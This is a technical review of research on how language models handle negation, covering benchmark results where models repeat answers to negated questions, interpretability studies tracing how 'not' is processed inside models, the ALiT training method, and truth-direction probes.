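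Across 29 models, average accuracy was 52.3% when the negation was a prefix, as in "incorrect" or "invalid", and 33.6% when it was the word "not". The gap was much larger for some of the strongest models:

| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | Answered "yes", prefix | Answered "yes", "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
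| Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |

"Is it not correct that Paris is in France?" is a common way of inviting agreement, and most people would answer "yes". The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity. A model would answer "yes" whether it took the question as an invitation to agree or overlooked "not", so the scores don't establish that Claude Sonnet 4.6 cannot understand "not".

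The ambiguity may not be the whole explanation, though. "Is it not probable that ...?" also invites agreement, but average accuracy on it was 56.5%, about the same as with a prefix, compared with 29.2% on "Does it not follow that ...?"

Many of the models also had a general preference for "yes" or "no". The researchers calculated each model's accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer was "yes" and for those whose correct answer was "no", then took the lower figure. Only 9 of the 29 models scored above 50% on this measure, and only 10 did when the researchers left out the negated questions. A wrong answer to a negated question may therefore have little to do with the negation.

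### Separating ignorance from insensitivity

A model can also be wrong because it lacks the correct fact. Suppose a model has learned that the capital of Australia is Sydney. Asked "What is not the capital of Australia?", it might answer "Canberra". That is wrong, but the model has handled "not" correctly by excluding Sydney. If the same model ignored "not" and answered "Sydney", it would be right by accident, as ALBERT was about the ant.

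Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, avoid both problems by asking each question with and without the negation. They count a failure, which they call negation blindness, only if the model answers the original question correctly and then gives the same answer to the negated one. The model that is wrong about Sydney would not count as a failure in either case, because it answers the original question incorrectly.

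Their questions come from TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, and each comes with a web page that contains the answer. One page describes how Jimi Hendrix set fire to his guitar at the 1967 Monterey Pop Festival. The researchers used the question about it in four tasks:

- In the yes-or-no task, the negation applies to the name, as in "Did {not Jimi Hendrix} set fire to his guitar ...?", where the braces mean "someone other than Jimi Hendrix". The researchers chose this odd wording because people can answer "yes" to both "Is Beijing the capital of China?" and "Isn't Beijing the capital of China?"
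- In the multiple-choice task, the model chooses between Hendrix and three other names for "Who did not set fire to his guitar ...?"
- In the cloze task, it fills the blank in "___ did not set fire to his guitar ...".
- In the open task, it answers the same question as in the multiple-choice task, but in its own words.

Kim and colleagues divide the number of failures by the total number of questions, including those that the model got wrong without the negation. A model can therefore get a better score by answering fewer of the original questions correctly. Dividing their score by the model's accuracy on the original questions corrects for this and gives the share of its correct answers that the model repeated when the question was negated. Each cell below gives the published score, then the corrected one, both in per cent.

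| Model | Yes or no | Multiple choice | Cloze | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 30.9 / 40.7 | 36.0 / 38.0 | 49.2 / 57.0 | 43.0 / 48.1 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 38.5 / 45.5 | 67.7 / 71.1 | 49.2 / 56.6 | 34.3 / 39.0 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 31.7 / 34.9 | 67.1 / 70.1 | 42.7 / 50.7 | 27.8 / 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 49.7 / 55.1 | 34.0 / 35.1 | 53.4 / 59.6 | 26.1 / 30.8 |

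The correction changes one of the paper's conclusions. Kim and colleagues say that ChatGPT showed the least negation blindness in the yes-or-no task, although Mistral was more accurate. But ChatGPT answered only 75.8% of the original questions correctly, compared with 91.0% for Mistral, and it repeated a larger share of its correct answers. Even before the correction, the two models differed by only three failures on a set of 356 questions, a size inferred from the percentages.

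All four models failed often under either calculation. The multiple-choice results are the most striking because the models did worse than chance. Three of the four options are acceptable answers to a negated question, so random guessing would be right 75% of the time, but the models' accuracy ranged from 31.2% to 64.6%.

Larger models did better. On the multiple-choice questions, the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 37 percentage points lower than the 8-billion-parameter version. This agrees with Vrabcová and colleagues' finding that sensitivity to negation generally rises with size in instruction-tuned models.

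The web pages make the results harder to compare with those from tests of stored facts. The model does not have to recall the answer because the pages contain it, but some of the failures may therefore be a kind of copying, as in the mispriming experiments.

### Production models in 2026

Yoon and colleagues asked most of their factual questions without supporting text. Their collection has 105,048 examples, each pairing a question or unfinished sentence with a negated version. They negated the originals by inserting "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so one original can produce up to four examples. The examples come from PopQA and RippleEdits, which contain facts about the world; PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds, which contain reasoning problems about invented people or places; and GQA and PTR, which contain questions about images.

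The researchers tested eight models on about half of the examples and kept the rest for studying and training models. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they calculate the answer change rate by dividing by the number of original questions that the model answered correctly. The table shows the answer change rates on the two factual sources, the average over all the sources, and accuracy on the original questions, all as percentages. Llama and OLMo cannot process images, so their averages cover four sources.

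| Model | PopQA | RippleEdits | All sources | Accuracy on original questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 billion parameters | 40.8 | 14.1 | 39.1 | 32.6 |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 58.1 | 31.1 | 47.4 | 41.9 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 68.2 | 44.8 | 62.6 | 44.8 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9 billion | 55.4 | 52.5 | 52.9 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 43.3 | 13.5 | 28.9 | 39.3 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 56.2 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 32.4 |
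| GPT-5.6 Luna | 55.3 | 43.6 | 48.0 | 52.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.3 | 51.0 | 60.3 | 54.3 |

On average, the models repeated between 37% and 71% of their correct answers. Of the two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna repeated its answer for 44.7% of the PopQA pairs and 56.4% of the RippleEdits pairs, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 33.7% and 49.0%. Both answered more of the original questions correctly than any of the open models, but Gemma 3 27B changed its answer slightly more often on average than Claude Sonnet 5. The rates aren't exactly comparable, because each covers only the questions that model had answered correctly.

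All eight models changed their answers less often on RippleEdits than on PopQA. PopQA contains questions such as "What is not the capital of India?", while RippleEdits contains unfinished sentences such as "The occupation of Enrico Chiesa is not ___". The two sources also contain different facts, so the format may not explain the difference. But all four models in the study by Kim and colleagues also repeated their answers more often in the cloze task than in the open task, and those two tasks used the same facts.

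When the models changed their answers, the new answer was usually of the right kind, such as another city. This was true of 92.3% of GPT-5.6 Luna's changed answers on PopQA and 98.4% of Claude Sonnet 5's. Combined with how often each model changed its answer, this means GPT-5.6 Luna gave a different answer of the right kind for about 51% of the PopQA pairs and Claude Sonnet 5 for about 65%. Some of those answers could be wrong if the original question has several right answers.

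GPT-5.6 Luna also judged whether each answer had changed, including its own. This probably made little difference to the results. In a check of Gemma 3 12B's answers, it agreed with the majority of three human markers 98% of the time on whether an answer was repeated.

### Why repetition rises with confidence

Yoon and colleagues found that the more confident each of the six open models had been in its original answer, the less often it changed that answer when the question was negated. People should show the opposite tendency, since someone who is certain that Madrid is the capital of Spain should find it easy to name a city that isn't. The study measured confidence by the average log probability of the tokens in the original answer. The strength of the relationship varied from model to model.

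A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a model's original answer leads the best alternative by $m$ logits, and that adding "not" reduces the lead by $d$. The model repeats its answer if

$$m > d$$

If the original answer is ten times as probable as the alternative, $m$ is about 2.3, and if it is a thousand times as probable, $m$ is about 6.9. A reduction of four logits would change the answer in the first case but not in the second. A model that used its knowledge of the answer to decide what to exclude would not have this problem, because $d$ would increase with $m$. Yoon and colleagues reached a similar explanation by examining components inside four of the models, and designed a training method that requires a larger shift for more confident answers.

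Kim and colleagues measured an answer's popularity by the number of visits to its Wikipedia page and found a related pattern. Models repeated popular answers more often, and Llama 3.1's score differed by 31 percentage points between the least and most popular quarters. Popular subjects presumably appear more often in training data, and models are presumably more confident about them, though the study did not measure confidence.

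Models' preference for certain replacement answers is another factor. When asked for something that is not the capital of a country, a model may repeatedly name Paris, which is usually acceptable but wrong if the country is France. Gemma 3 12B changed 53.2% of its answers when the original answer differed from its favourite replacement and 34.2% when they were the same. Yoon and colleagues found a difference in the same direction in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and source they compared.

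Part of this difference follows from how they identified the favourites. They took the most frequent answer to the negated questions, including repetitions. If a model often repeats "football" in questions about sports, "football" can become its favourite "replacement" for that reason alone. The group in which the two answers match will then contain many repetitions by construction.

### Could the question look like a slip?

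Almost any name correctly answers "What is not the capital of Spain?", so it is hard to see why anyone would ask. A reader might reasonably suspect a typo, perhaps "not" for "now", and reply "Madrid" to be helpful. If models do the same, their answers show how they handle a strange request, not whether they understand negation.

Yoon and colleagues' checks on their questions do not rule this out. They had GPT-5.6 Luna judge whether each negated question was grammatical, had one clear meaning, and negated the whole of the original question. It rejected 17% of the 126,756 candidates, mostly under the third criterion, and often because "never" added a reference to time. But the researchers had told it not to reject a question for being unusual in conversation. Three of them checked a sample of 240 under the same criteria. The remaining questions have a clear literal meaning, but nobody checked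 whether people would ask them.

Other evidence makes a typing error an unlikely explanation for most of the failures. Kim and colleagues tested questions from another collection, Natural Questions, using a variety of negations, including "never", "hardly" and "by no means", a phrase nobody types by accident. The four models scored between 36.3% and 46.2%, the same range as with ordinary negation. The set was small, apparently only 91 questions, and the table seems to contain a copying error, since its accuracies for the original questions are identical to those for TriviaQA. Even so, the failures clearly persisted when the negation was unmistakable.

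The multiple-choice results also count against the objection. Exams often ask which option is not correct, so a list of options should make it clear that the negation is deliberate. But three of the four models repeated the original answer more often in the multiple-choice task than in the open one, two of them about twice as often.

A broader version of the objection is harder to dismiss. Even a reader who accepts that the writer meant "by no means" may find the question so pointless that the original answer seems the most useful reply. This could also explain the effect of confidence, because the better known a fact is, the stranger it is to ask for anything else. Neither study reports how people answer the same questions. The scores also do not distinguish a model that answers only "Madrid" from one that says it is assuming the question contains a mistake, although the second reply would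 be much less likely to mislead anyone.

### Reasoning before answering

How much these failures matter in practice also depends on whether a model can reason before answering, which most of these tests did not allow. García-Ferrero and colleagues looked only at the probabilities of "True" and "False", as did Barreto and Jana, and the study of probability words switched reasoning off wherever possible. Yoon and colleagues do not state whether their models could reason first, only that the open models always chose the most probable token.

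Kim and colleagues tested the effect directly. Asking models to reason step by step lowered the average score over the four tasks for every model, where lower is better:

| Model | Direct answer | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 39.8% | 34.8% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 47.4% | 40.1% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 42.4% | 35.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 40.8% | 29.0% |

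Claude 3.5 Haiku showed the largest improvement, with its score on the cloze task falling from 53.4% to 25.8%. But ChatGPT became slightly worse at the yes-or-no task, and Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the early steps can carry through to the final answer.

Training a model to reason had a much larger effect. After the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 (7 billion parameters) on 1,000 examples of extended reasoning, its score in the open task fell from 46.9% to 17.4%, while its accuracy on the original questions fell only from 88.8% to 86.0%. As a share of its correct answers, repetitions fell from 53% to 20%. The comparison does not separate the effect of the training from the effect of writing more before answering. In either case, the model had often been able to use the negation but had not done so when it answered directly.

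Discussion between models also helped. ChatGPT, Llama and Claude had an average score of 24.5% (lower is better) when they exchanged arguments before a final answer, better than any of them achieved alone with direct answers. A majority vote without discussion gave 46.5%, so combining answers was not enough.

None of these studies tested the most capable models available in late 2026. The newest commercial models they cover are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. If those two were tested without reasoning, and reasoning helps them as much as it helped the small Qwen model, users who turn reasoning on would see far fewer repeated answers than Yoon and colleagues report.

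## How negation is processed inside the model, 2024 to 2026

Kim and colleagues' experiments with reasoning suggest that a model can often take "not" into account but fails to when it answers directly. Researchers investigate what happens to the negation in these cases by examining the model's calculations between reading a question and choosing a word.

### Switching parts off and swapping them

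A language model processes text in layers; Llama 3.1 8B has 32. For each token, the model keeps a long list of numbers, its internal state at that position, and every layer updates these numbers. Within each layer, attention heads add information from earlier tokens, while neurons use only the state at their own position. Many neurons raise or lower the scores of particular words. The model calculates its next word from the final state at the last position, so "not" can influence the answer only if its effects reach that position.

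Researchers test a component by interfering with it. In ablation, they switch it off, for example by setting its output to zero. If the model then gets fewer negated questions right, the component was helping. In activation patching, they run the model on a question and its negated version, then insert the component's output from one run into the other. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" but goes back to "Madrid" when researchers replace one attention head's output with its output from the question without "not". That head must have carried part of the effect of the negation.

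Almost any interference with a model can change its answer, so careful researchers repeat the test with randomly chosen components. Even when the result is clear, the component may also do other things, and other parts of the model may be able to do the same job.

A third method, the logit lens, converts a component's output directly into scores for words, without changing the model. If "solid" scores near the top, the component was probably making the model more likely to output "solid".

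### A few heads in GPT-2

Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2*, applied ablation and patching to the smallest version of GPT-2. They wrote 12,000 negated pairs about capitals, abilities, jobs and other topics, and calculated a "Negation Effect Score" for each:

$$\text{NES} = \log p(t \mid \text{affirmative}) - \log p(t \mid \text{negated})$$

Here $t$ is the same target word in both halves of the pair. For pairs about abilities, such as "can jump" and "cannot jump", patching had the most effect in layers 4 to 6 of the model's 12, particularly in two heads. Switching off the most influential heads in the negated sentences raised the average score, while switching off random heads made little difference. The researchers concluded that GPT-2 processes negation mainly in these heads.

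A positive score means that the target word became less probable after the negation. If the target is "Paris" in "The capital of France is (not) ___", the drop is correct. Al Mofael and colleagues nevertheless treat a positive score as a failure, so they report that GPT-2 failed on every pair about capitals. The average score for capitals was 2.04, which means the probability of the target typically fell to about an eighth of its original value.

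This also changes what the ablation result means. Switching off the heads made the target less probable in the negated sentence, so they had been raising the probability of the word that "not" should rule out. Al Mofael and colleagues suggest something similar when discussing a second test set, where ablation had the opposite effect. There the average score fell only from 0.762 to 0.755, which corresponds to a change of less than 1% in the target's probability. The study shows that a few heads influence the outcome, but not that they help with negation.

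### The right direction but the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues studied six larger autoregressive models, with roughly 7 billion parameters each and no instruction tuning. They worded each of 162 questions in four ways, which gave 648 negated pairs. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___", with "frog" and "dog" as the two answers. Accuracy here means how often a model prefers the true completion.

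The table shows the results in per cent. The last two columns come from an experiment in which the researchers disabled attention in the later layers.

| Model | Affirmative accuracy | Negated accuracy | Directional shift | Negated accuracy, late attention disabled | Disabled from layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2 | 50.5 | 97.4 | 67.8 | 17 of 32 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 93.5 | 57.6 | 96.0 | 65.4 | 23 of 28 |
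| Qwen 3 | 91.8 | 55.7 | 95.2 | 64.2 | 28 of 36 |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5 | 49.7 | 97.5 | 66.1 | 27 of 42 |
| Mistral | 96.3 | 45.2 | 95.1 | 65.9 | 18 of 32 |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3 | 54.0 | 97.8 | 68.7 | 21 of 32 |

A directional shift on at least 95% of pairs shows that the models weren't guessing, even though negated accuracy was about 50%. To check whether the shift was due to chance, Zhou and colleagues replaced the two answers with random words 500 times, and the average shift was never as large. The results also didn't depend much on the choice of "dog" and "frog". When the researchers averaged over several correct and several incorrect answers, negated accuracy rose only to between 53% and 64%.

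Zhou and colleagues used publicly released copies of OLMo 2 from different stages of its training to trace how the pattern arose. Accuracy on negated questions dropped sharply early in training and then partly recovered, although the odds shifted in the right direction from an early stage. This resembles the U-shaped scaling that Wei and colleagues reported for PaLM, and may have a similar cause.

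### Disabling late attention

Zhou and colleagues suspected that attention in the later layers was pushing the models back towards the affirmative answer. To test this, they forced every attention head from a chosen layer onwards to use only two tokens, the current one and a meaningless marker at the start of the text. This stopped any more information from the rest of the sentence from reaching the last position, while the neurons continued to work as usual. Heads at the last position normally put 64% to 80% of their attention on these two tokens anyway, and they seem to attend to the marker when they have no useful information to add.

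Accuracy on negated prompts rose in all six models, to between 64% and 69%. Disabling attention lowered accuracy on affirmative prompts only slightly, because the models had almost reached their normal accuracy on those prompts by the layer where the researchers disabled it.

These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because Zhou and colleagues tried many starting layers and report the best one for each model on the same prompts. Even so, the improvement amounts to only 18% to 38% of each model's errors, and about a third of the negated answers were still wrong. Late attention therefore causes only some of the failures.

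### Pushing down "gas" or building "not a gas"

Since "not" does shift the odds, some part of the model must process it. Zhou and colleagues considered two ways this could work:

- **Suppression:** For "An animal that is not an amphibian", the model promotes animals in general and then pushes down the amphibians.
- **Construction:** The model combines "not" and "amphibian" into a new concept, which promotes suitable words such as "mammal" directly.

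The researchers looked for evidence of both in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. By layer 4 of Llama, a simple classifier could tell from the state at the negated word whether "not" had come before it. Disabling attention around layer 14 at the last position sharply reduced accuracy on negated questions, which showed that this attention was essential for the next step. Disabling attention around layer 17 improved accuracy, which suggests that the unhelpful heads are there.

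The logit lens gave an idea of what the essential heads contributed. Their output promoted "solid" after "not a gas", "America" after "not in Asia", and "inland" after "not located near the ocean". Another language model searched the ten most promoted words in each of nine layers and, for more than 80% of the prompts, found at least one related to the negated phrase as a whole, as "solid" is to "not a gas". For more than 30% of prompts, it found a word related to the negated concept itself among the ten most suppressed words, such as "European" for "not in Europe".

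Some neurons in later layers then promoted particular answers. Zhou and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which splits the combined output of many neurons into parts that are easier to interpret. They inspected about 20 prompts by hand and found 13 interpretable parts in 8 of them. One part promoted "Windows" and ".exe" in a prompt that asked for operating systems that are not open source.

Zhou and colleagues concluded that models use both methods but rely more on construction. The examples are good evidence that models use construction. The comparison between 80% and 30% is weaker evidence about which method matters more, because a prompt counted if just one of 90 words was related, and the instructions allowed indirect connections, such as "remaining" for "not biodegradable". Searching the affirmative prompts in the same way would show how often such words turn up by chance.

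A head that normally supports "frog" could also suppress it by supporting it less after "not". This search would miss that, because "frog" would lose probability without appearing among the head's most suppressed words.

### What does "not" apply to?

Before a model can construct "not an amphibian", it has to work out the scope of the negation, which is the set of words "not" applies to. Kletz and colleagues found signs of this in their classifiers for BERT and RoBERTa. Words inside the scope carried slightly more information about whether "not" was present than words outside the scope at the same distance from "not". But words in general carried more information about other words in their own clause, so the models may have been tracking clauses rather than negation.

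Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026), in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*, studied negation scope, the words that a negation applies to, in two autoregressive models, GPT-J (6 billion parameters) and Qwen 3 (4 billion). They gave each model ten solved examples of a task and summarised its internal activity as a single list of numbers. They then inserted that list into the model while it worked on a new sentence without any examples. When the task was to pick out the negation word, the model succeeded on 80% to 90% of the sentences that it could solve with examples. When the task was to find the words that the negation applied to, it succeeded on at most about half. They point out that the second task's longer answers may account for part of the difference, but the models still seem to represent the task of finding a negation word more clearly than that of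 finding its scope.

### From "not" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues traced negation in more ordinary questions, such as "What is not the capital of Spain?" Their main example is Gemma 3 12B, an instruction-tuned model with 48 layers. They began with 1,540 pairs on which the model had succeeded, meaning it changed its answer to another of the right kind.

To measure the effect of an intervention, they used the gap $g$ between the log probabilities of the new and original answers, here "Paris" and "Madrid":

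$$\text{gap shift} = \frac{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{intervention}}}{g_{\text{negated}} - g_{\text{original}}}$$

An intervention that has no effect scores 0%, and one that completely undoes the effect of "not" scores 100%. The results suggest the following sequence:

1. **"Not" affects the words that define the kind of answer.** In layers 8 to 11, information moves from "not" to words like "the capital of". Replacing this information gave a gap shift of 15.1%. In layers 22 to 25, the effect reaches the last position through these and other words. Replacing the direct connection from "not" to the last position gave a gap shift of only 1.3%.
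2. **A common signal appears at the last position.** "Not" changes the state there in much the same direction whatever the question is. Around layer 22, the changes for individual questions had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with their mean, where 1 would indicate identical directions. Subtracting this "negation signal" near layer 25 brought back the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.
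3. **Heads retrieve the original answer less strongly.** In the question without "not", some heads draw on "Spain" and support "Madrid". With "not", they pay less attention to "Spain" and give "Madrid" less support.
4. **Other heads strengthen the category.** They pay more attention to "the capital of", and their output supports many cities without consistently favouring one.
5. **Neurons promote a favoured alternative.** They raise "Paris" relative to other cities, and they tend to favour similar candidates whatever the original answer was.

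The signal is so similar across questions that it cannot contain much information about the new answer, which the model must produce in later layers. The last step also explains why favourite replacements cause errors, since the neurons' output does not reliably depend on which answer the question excludes.

### How much the identified parts explain

The evidence for steps 3 to 5 comes mainly from patching. Yoon and colleagues selected the five heads whose attention changed most and the 256 neurons that seemed to contribute most to the new answer. They then replaced the outputs of these components with those produced without "not". Restoring the heads gave a gap shift of 21.4%, compared with 2.1% for random heads, and restoring the neurons gave 24.7%, compared with 0.1%. Restoring both gave 35.2%, so these components matter, but most of the effect of negation remained.

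No single head seems to be decisive. Head 13 in layer 31 is the clearest example of weaker retrieval, but restoring only what it drew from words like "Spain" produced a gap shift of just 0.8%. The neurons also do more than promote an alternative. When the researchers doubled the neurons' reaction to "not", the log probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06. The alternative became more likely relative to the original answer only because its log probability fell less.

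The evidence for the common signal is weaker outside the Gemma models. At the layers that Yoon and colleagues compared in detail, subtracting the signal raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen 3.5 9B and from 19.6% to 19.7% in Llama 3.1 8B. The most effective layer differed between models, and Llama's was much earlier than the one compared here.

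Yoon and colleagues contrast this process with two-stage accounts of how people handle negation, like that of Fischler and colleagues. The models appear to weaken the original answer instead of using it to identify what to avoid. Yoon and colleagues did not test people on the same questions, so the comparison relies on older experiments with different tasks.

### Why the correction sometimes fails

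The findings above describe successful cases. Yoon and colleagues separately compared successes and failures on factual questions and found that the same process was active in both but weaker in the failures. Head 13 in layer 31 reduced its attention to words like "Spain" from 36.3% to 8.6% in the successes, but only from 38.1% to 17.2% in the failures.

Question difficulty does not explain the difference. For 150 questions, the model succeeded with one form of negation, such as "not", but failed with another, such as "never". On these questions, the head's attention was still 8.5% in the successful versions and 16.2% in the failed ones.

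A difference like this could still be a side effect of failure, so the researchers tried to repair 606 failures by strengthening the process. When they removed everything that five retrieval heads had drawn from words like "Spain", the model still repeated its original answer 94.9% of the time. Doubling the reaction of the 256 neurons reduced repetition to 58.6%, and doing both reduced it to 57.6%. The same interventions on random components left it above 98%. The change in attention is a good indicator of failure, but increasing it further repaired few answers.

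It is also unclear why models repeat confident answers more often. Stronger initial support for those answers from the retrieval heads does not seem to be the reason. Yoon and colleagues measured this support in the questions without "not". In three of the four models, it did not clearly differ between the cases that later failed and the others, and in Gemma 3 4B it was weaker in the failures.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

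Zhou and colleagues attribute errors to late attention that overrides the negation, while Yoon and colleagues attribute them to a correction that is too weak. The two explanations are similar because both extra support for the answer to the un-negated question and a weak correction make that answer more likely to remain the model's top choice.

The two papers may be describing some of the same behaviour. When Gemma 3 12B fails in Yoon and colleagues' study, an attention head about two thirds of the way through the model still draws on "Spain" and so presumably still supports "Madrid". Zhou and colleagues got their best result for Gemma 2, an earlier model in the same series, by disabling attention from about two thirds of the way through onward.

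The repairs differed in strength, however. Zhou and colleagues removed a third of Gemma 2's errors by disabling every attention head in the later layers. Yoon and colleagues changed about 5% of Gemma 3 12B's failed answers by removing only what five retrieval heads had drawn from a few words. The broader intervention may explain the larger effect. The studies also scored answers differently, as Zhou and colleagues compared two given answers and Yoon and colleagues let the model answer freely.

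The difference in prompts matters more for the debate about construction. "Not a gas" corresponds to familiar concepts, solids and liquids, and a model can promote words related to them. "Not the capital of Spain" covers every other city in the world, so no familiar concept matches it. With nothing specific to construct, a model might well default to the category and a member it often produces, as Yoon and colleagues found. Zhou and colleagues also used models without instruction tuning, so training could account for some of the differences. Disabling late attention on questions like the one about Spain would test more directly whether the accounts agree.

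### Training a larger correction for confident answers

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training, or ALiT. It takes the change that "not" already causes in a model's logits and exaggerates it until another answer wins. The target logits for the first token of the answer are

$$\tilde{\ell}(\beta) = \ell(x) + \beta\,[\ell(x_{\text{neg}}) - \ell(x)], \qquad \beta \geq 1$$

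where $\ell(x)$ and $\ell(x_{\text{neg}})$ are the model's logits for the original and negated questions before training. With $\beta = 1$, the target is just what the model already predicts for the negated question. A larger $\beta$ amplifies the effect of "not".

The method chooses the smallest $\beta$ that puts another token ahead of the original top answer by at least $\alpha m$, where $m$ is the original answer's lead over the runner-up before negation. The researchers used $\alpha = 1$, so the new answer must lead by at least as much as the original answer did.

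Suppose that "Madrid" leads "Paris" by $m = 4$ logits and that "not" reduces the lead by $d = 3$. "Madrid" is still ahead by one. To put "Paris" ahead by four, the target must satisfy

$$m - \beta d = -m, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta = \frac{2m}{d} \approx 2.7$$

If "Madrid" had started eight logits ahead and "not" had caused the same reduction, $\beta$ would be about 5.3. The researchers capped $\beta$ at 20. If "not" does not favour any other token, no value of $\beta$ can produce the required lead, so the method keeps the model's existing prediction as the target and the model learns nothing new from that pair.

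Training adjusts the model's probabilities for the negated question to match the target. A second term penalises changes to its answers to the original questions:

$$\mathcal{L} = D_{\text{KL}}(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{neg}}) \,\|\, \tilde{p}) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{orig}}$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far the model's probabilities $p_\theta$ are from the target probabilities $\tilde{p}$, which are the softmax of the target logits. The weight $\lambda$ was 4.

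### Changing the answer without losing its kind or variety

Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on 14,951 pairs from PopQA and compared ALiT with three other methods:

- Unlikelihood training penalises the original answer after "not", as in Hosseini and colleagues' work on BERT.
- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer a replacement answer over the original one.
- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to produce a replacement.

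For DPO and supervised fine-tuning, the researchers took the replacement from another question of the same type, such as another question about capitals. All the methods included the same penalty for changing answers to the original questions.

The table shows results in per cent, first for new PopQA questions and then for the other five sources. Variety is 100% minus the most common answer's share of answers, averaged over groups of similar questions.

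| Training | Answer change rate | Changed answers of the right kind | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.1 / 46.9 | 99.7 / 96.6 | 90.9 / 80.1 |
| ALiT | 96.6 / 85.0 | 99.9 / 97.6 | 86.5 / 76.3 |
| Unlikelihood | 100.0 / 89.4 | 54.0 / 57.7 | 75.2 / 84.5 |
| DPO | 100.0 / 99.2 | 42.8 / 52.6 | 73.6 / 83.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8 / 86.5 | 100.0 / 99.1 | 8.0 / 39.1 |

Unlikelihood training and DPO almost eliminated repetition on PopQA, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. BERT had a similar problem after unlikelihood training, which penalizes the original answer without supplying a replacement. DPO supplies a suitable replacement, but it rewards a model only for making that replacement more probable relative to the original answer, so the model can succeed just by making the original very improbable.

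After supervised fine-tuning, the model still gave the right kind of answer but often repeated the same one. On PopQA, the most common answer in each group accounted for 92% of replies on average. This can happen even when the replacements in training are random. If a model learns to give many cities nearly equal probability and always outputs the most probable one, it will repeat the same city even if that city is only slightly more probable than the others.

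Variety may not matter to someone who only wants the name of a city that isn't the capital of Spain, but it does matter when the model's favourite answer is the one the question excludes. In those cases, supervised fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%. When the favourite was a different answer, the rate was 94.8% with supervised fine-tuning and 67.1% with ALiT.

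The two ALiT figures are hard to reconcile with the table. An overall rate should lie between the rates for the two groups, but ALiT's overall rates of 96.6% and 85.0% are both higher than 67.1%. Weighting the six sources differently might explain part of the discrepancy. The 40.2% rate still means that ALiT left most of these errors in place, which makes sense because exaggerating the model's own reaction to "not" also exaggerates its preference for a favourite.

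ALiT had little effect on the model's other abilities. Accuracy on the original questions changed by at most half a percentage point, and the average score on four general tests fell from 78.0% to 77.7%. The comparison covers one trained model and measures whether an answer changed and was of the right kind, not whether it was true.

### Reading the truth of a negated statement

Researchers have also trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal state whether a statement is true. If probes work on negated statements, the state must contain information about the truth of the whole statement, not just about whether its words go together.

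Levinstein and Herrmann found early on that probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones (recounted in Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). Bürger and colleagues (2024) explained this by identifying two directions in the model's state. One separates true from false statements with or without "not", while the other gives opposite results for affirmative and negated statements. A probe trained only on affirmative statements can learn either direction.

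Poulis and colleagues found that whether a probe works on negated statements depends on the layer. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes misclassified almost all the negated statements. They had evidently learned to detect whether the city and country match, but a negated statement is true when they don't match. The same method worked well in the middle layers. Bürger and colleagues had examined layer 12, where the two directions were about equally strong.

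The training statements and the model may also matter. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained on both statements and their opposites worked better on new statements. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked whether wording alone could explain such results. A classifier that saw only the words scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish translations, compared with 96% and 99% for Marks and Tegmark's probes of two Llama 2 models. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues suggest that success depends more on the language model than on the type of probe, though they counted a probe as successful if it merely beat chance.

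A probe can find information that the model does not use. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probe results with the answers of six autoregressive models and their further-trained versions. In every model, the probes distinguished true from false negated statements about geography perfectly or almost perfectly. Several of the original models still gave poor answers when asked whether the statements were true, and further training corrected those answers.

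Laubrock swapped internal states between the original and further-trained versions of four models to find where the improvement came from. By the middle layers, it depended on the states at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one model. The training seems mainly to have changed how the models used information they already had. Judging a negated statement is easier in one respect than answering a negated question, though, because the model does not have to find an alternative. An instruction-tuned model may correctly reject "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" and still reply "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital.
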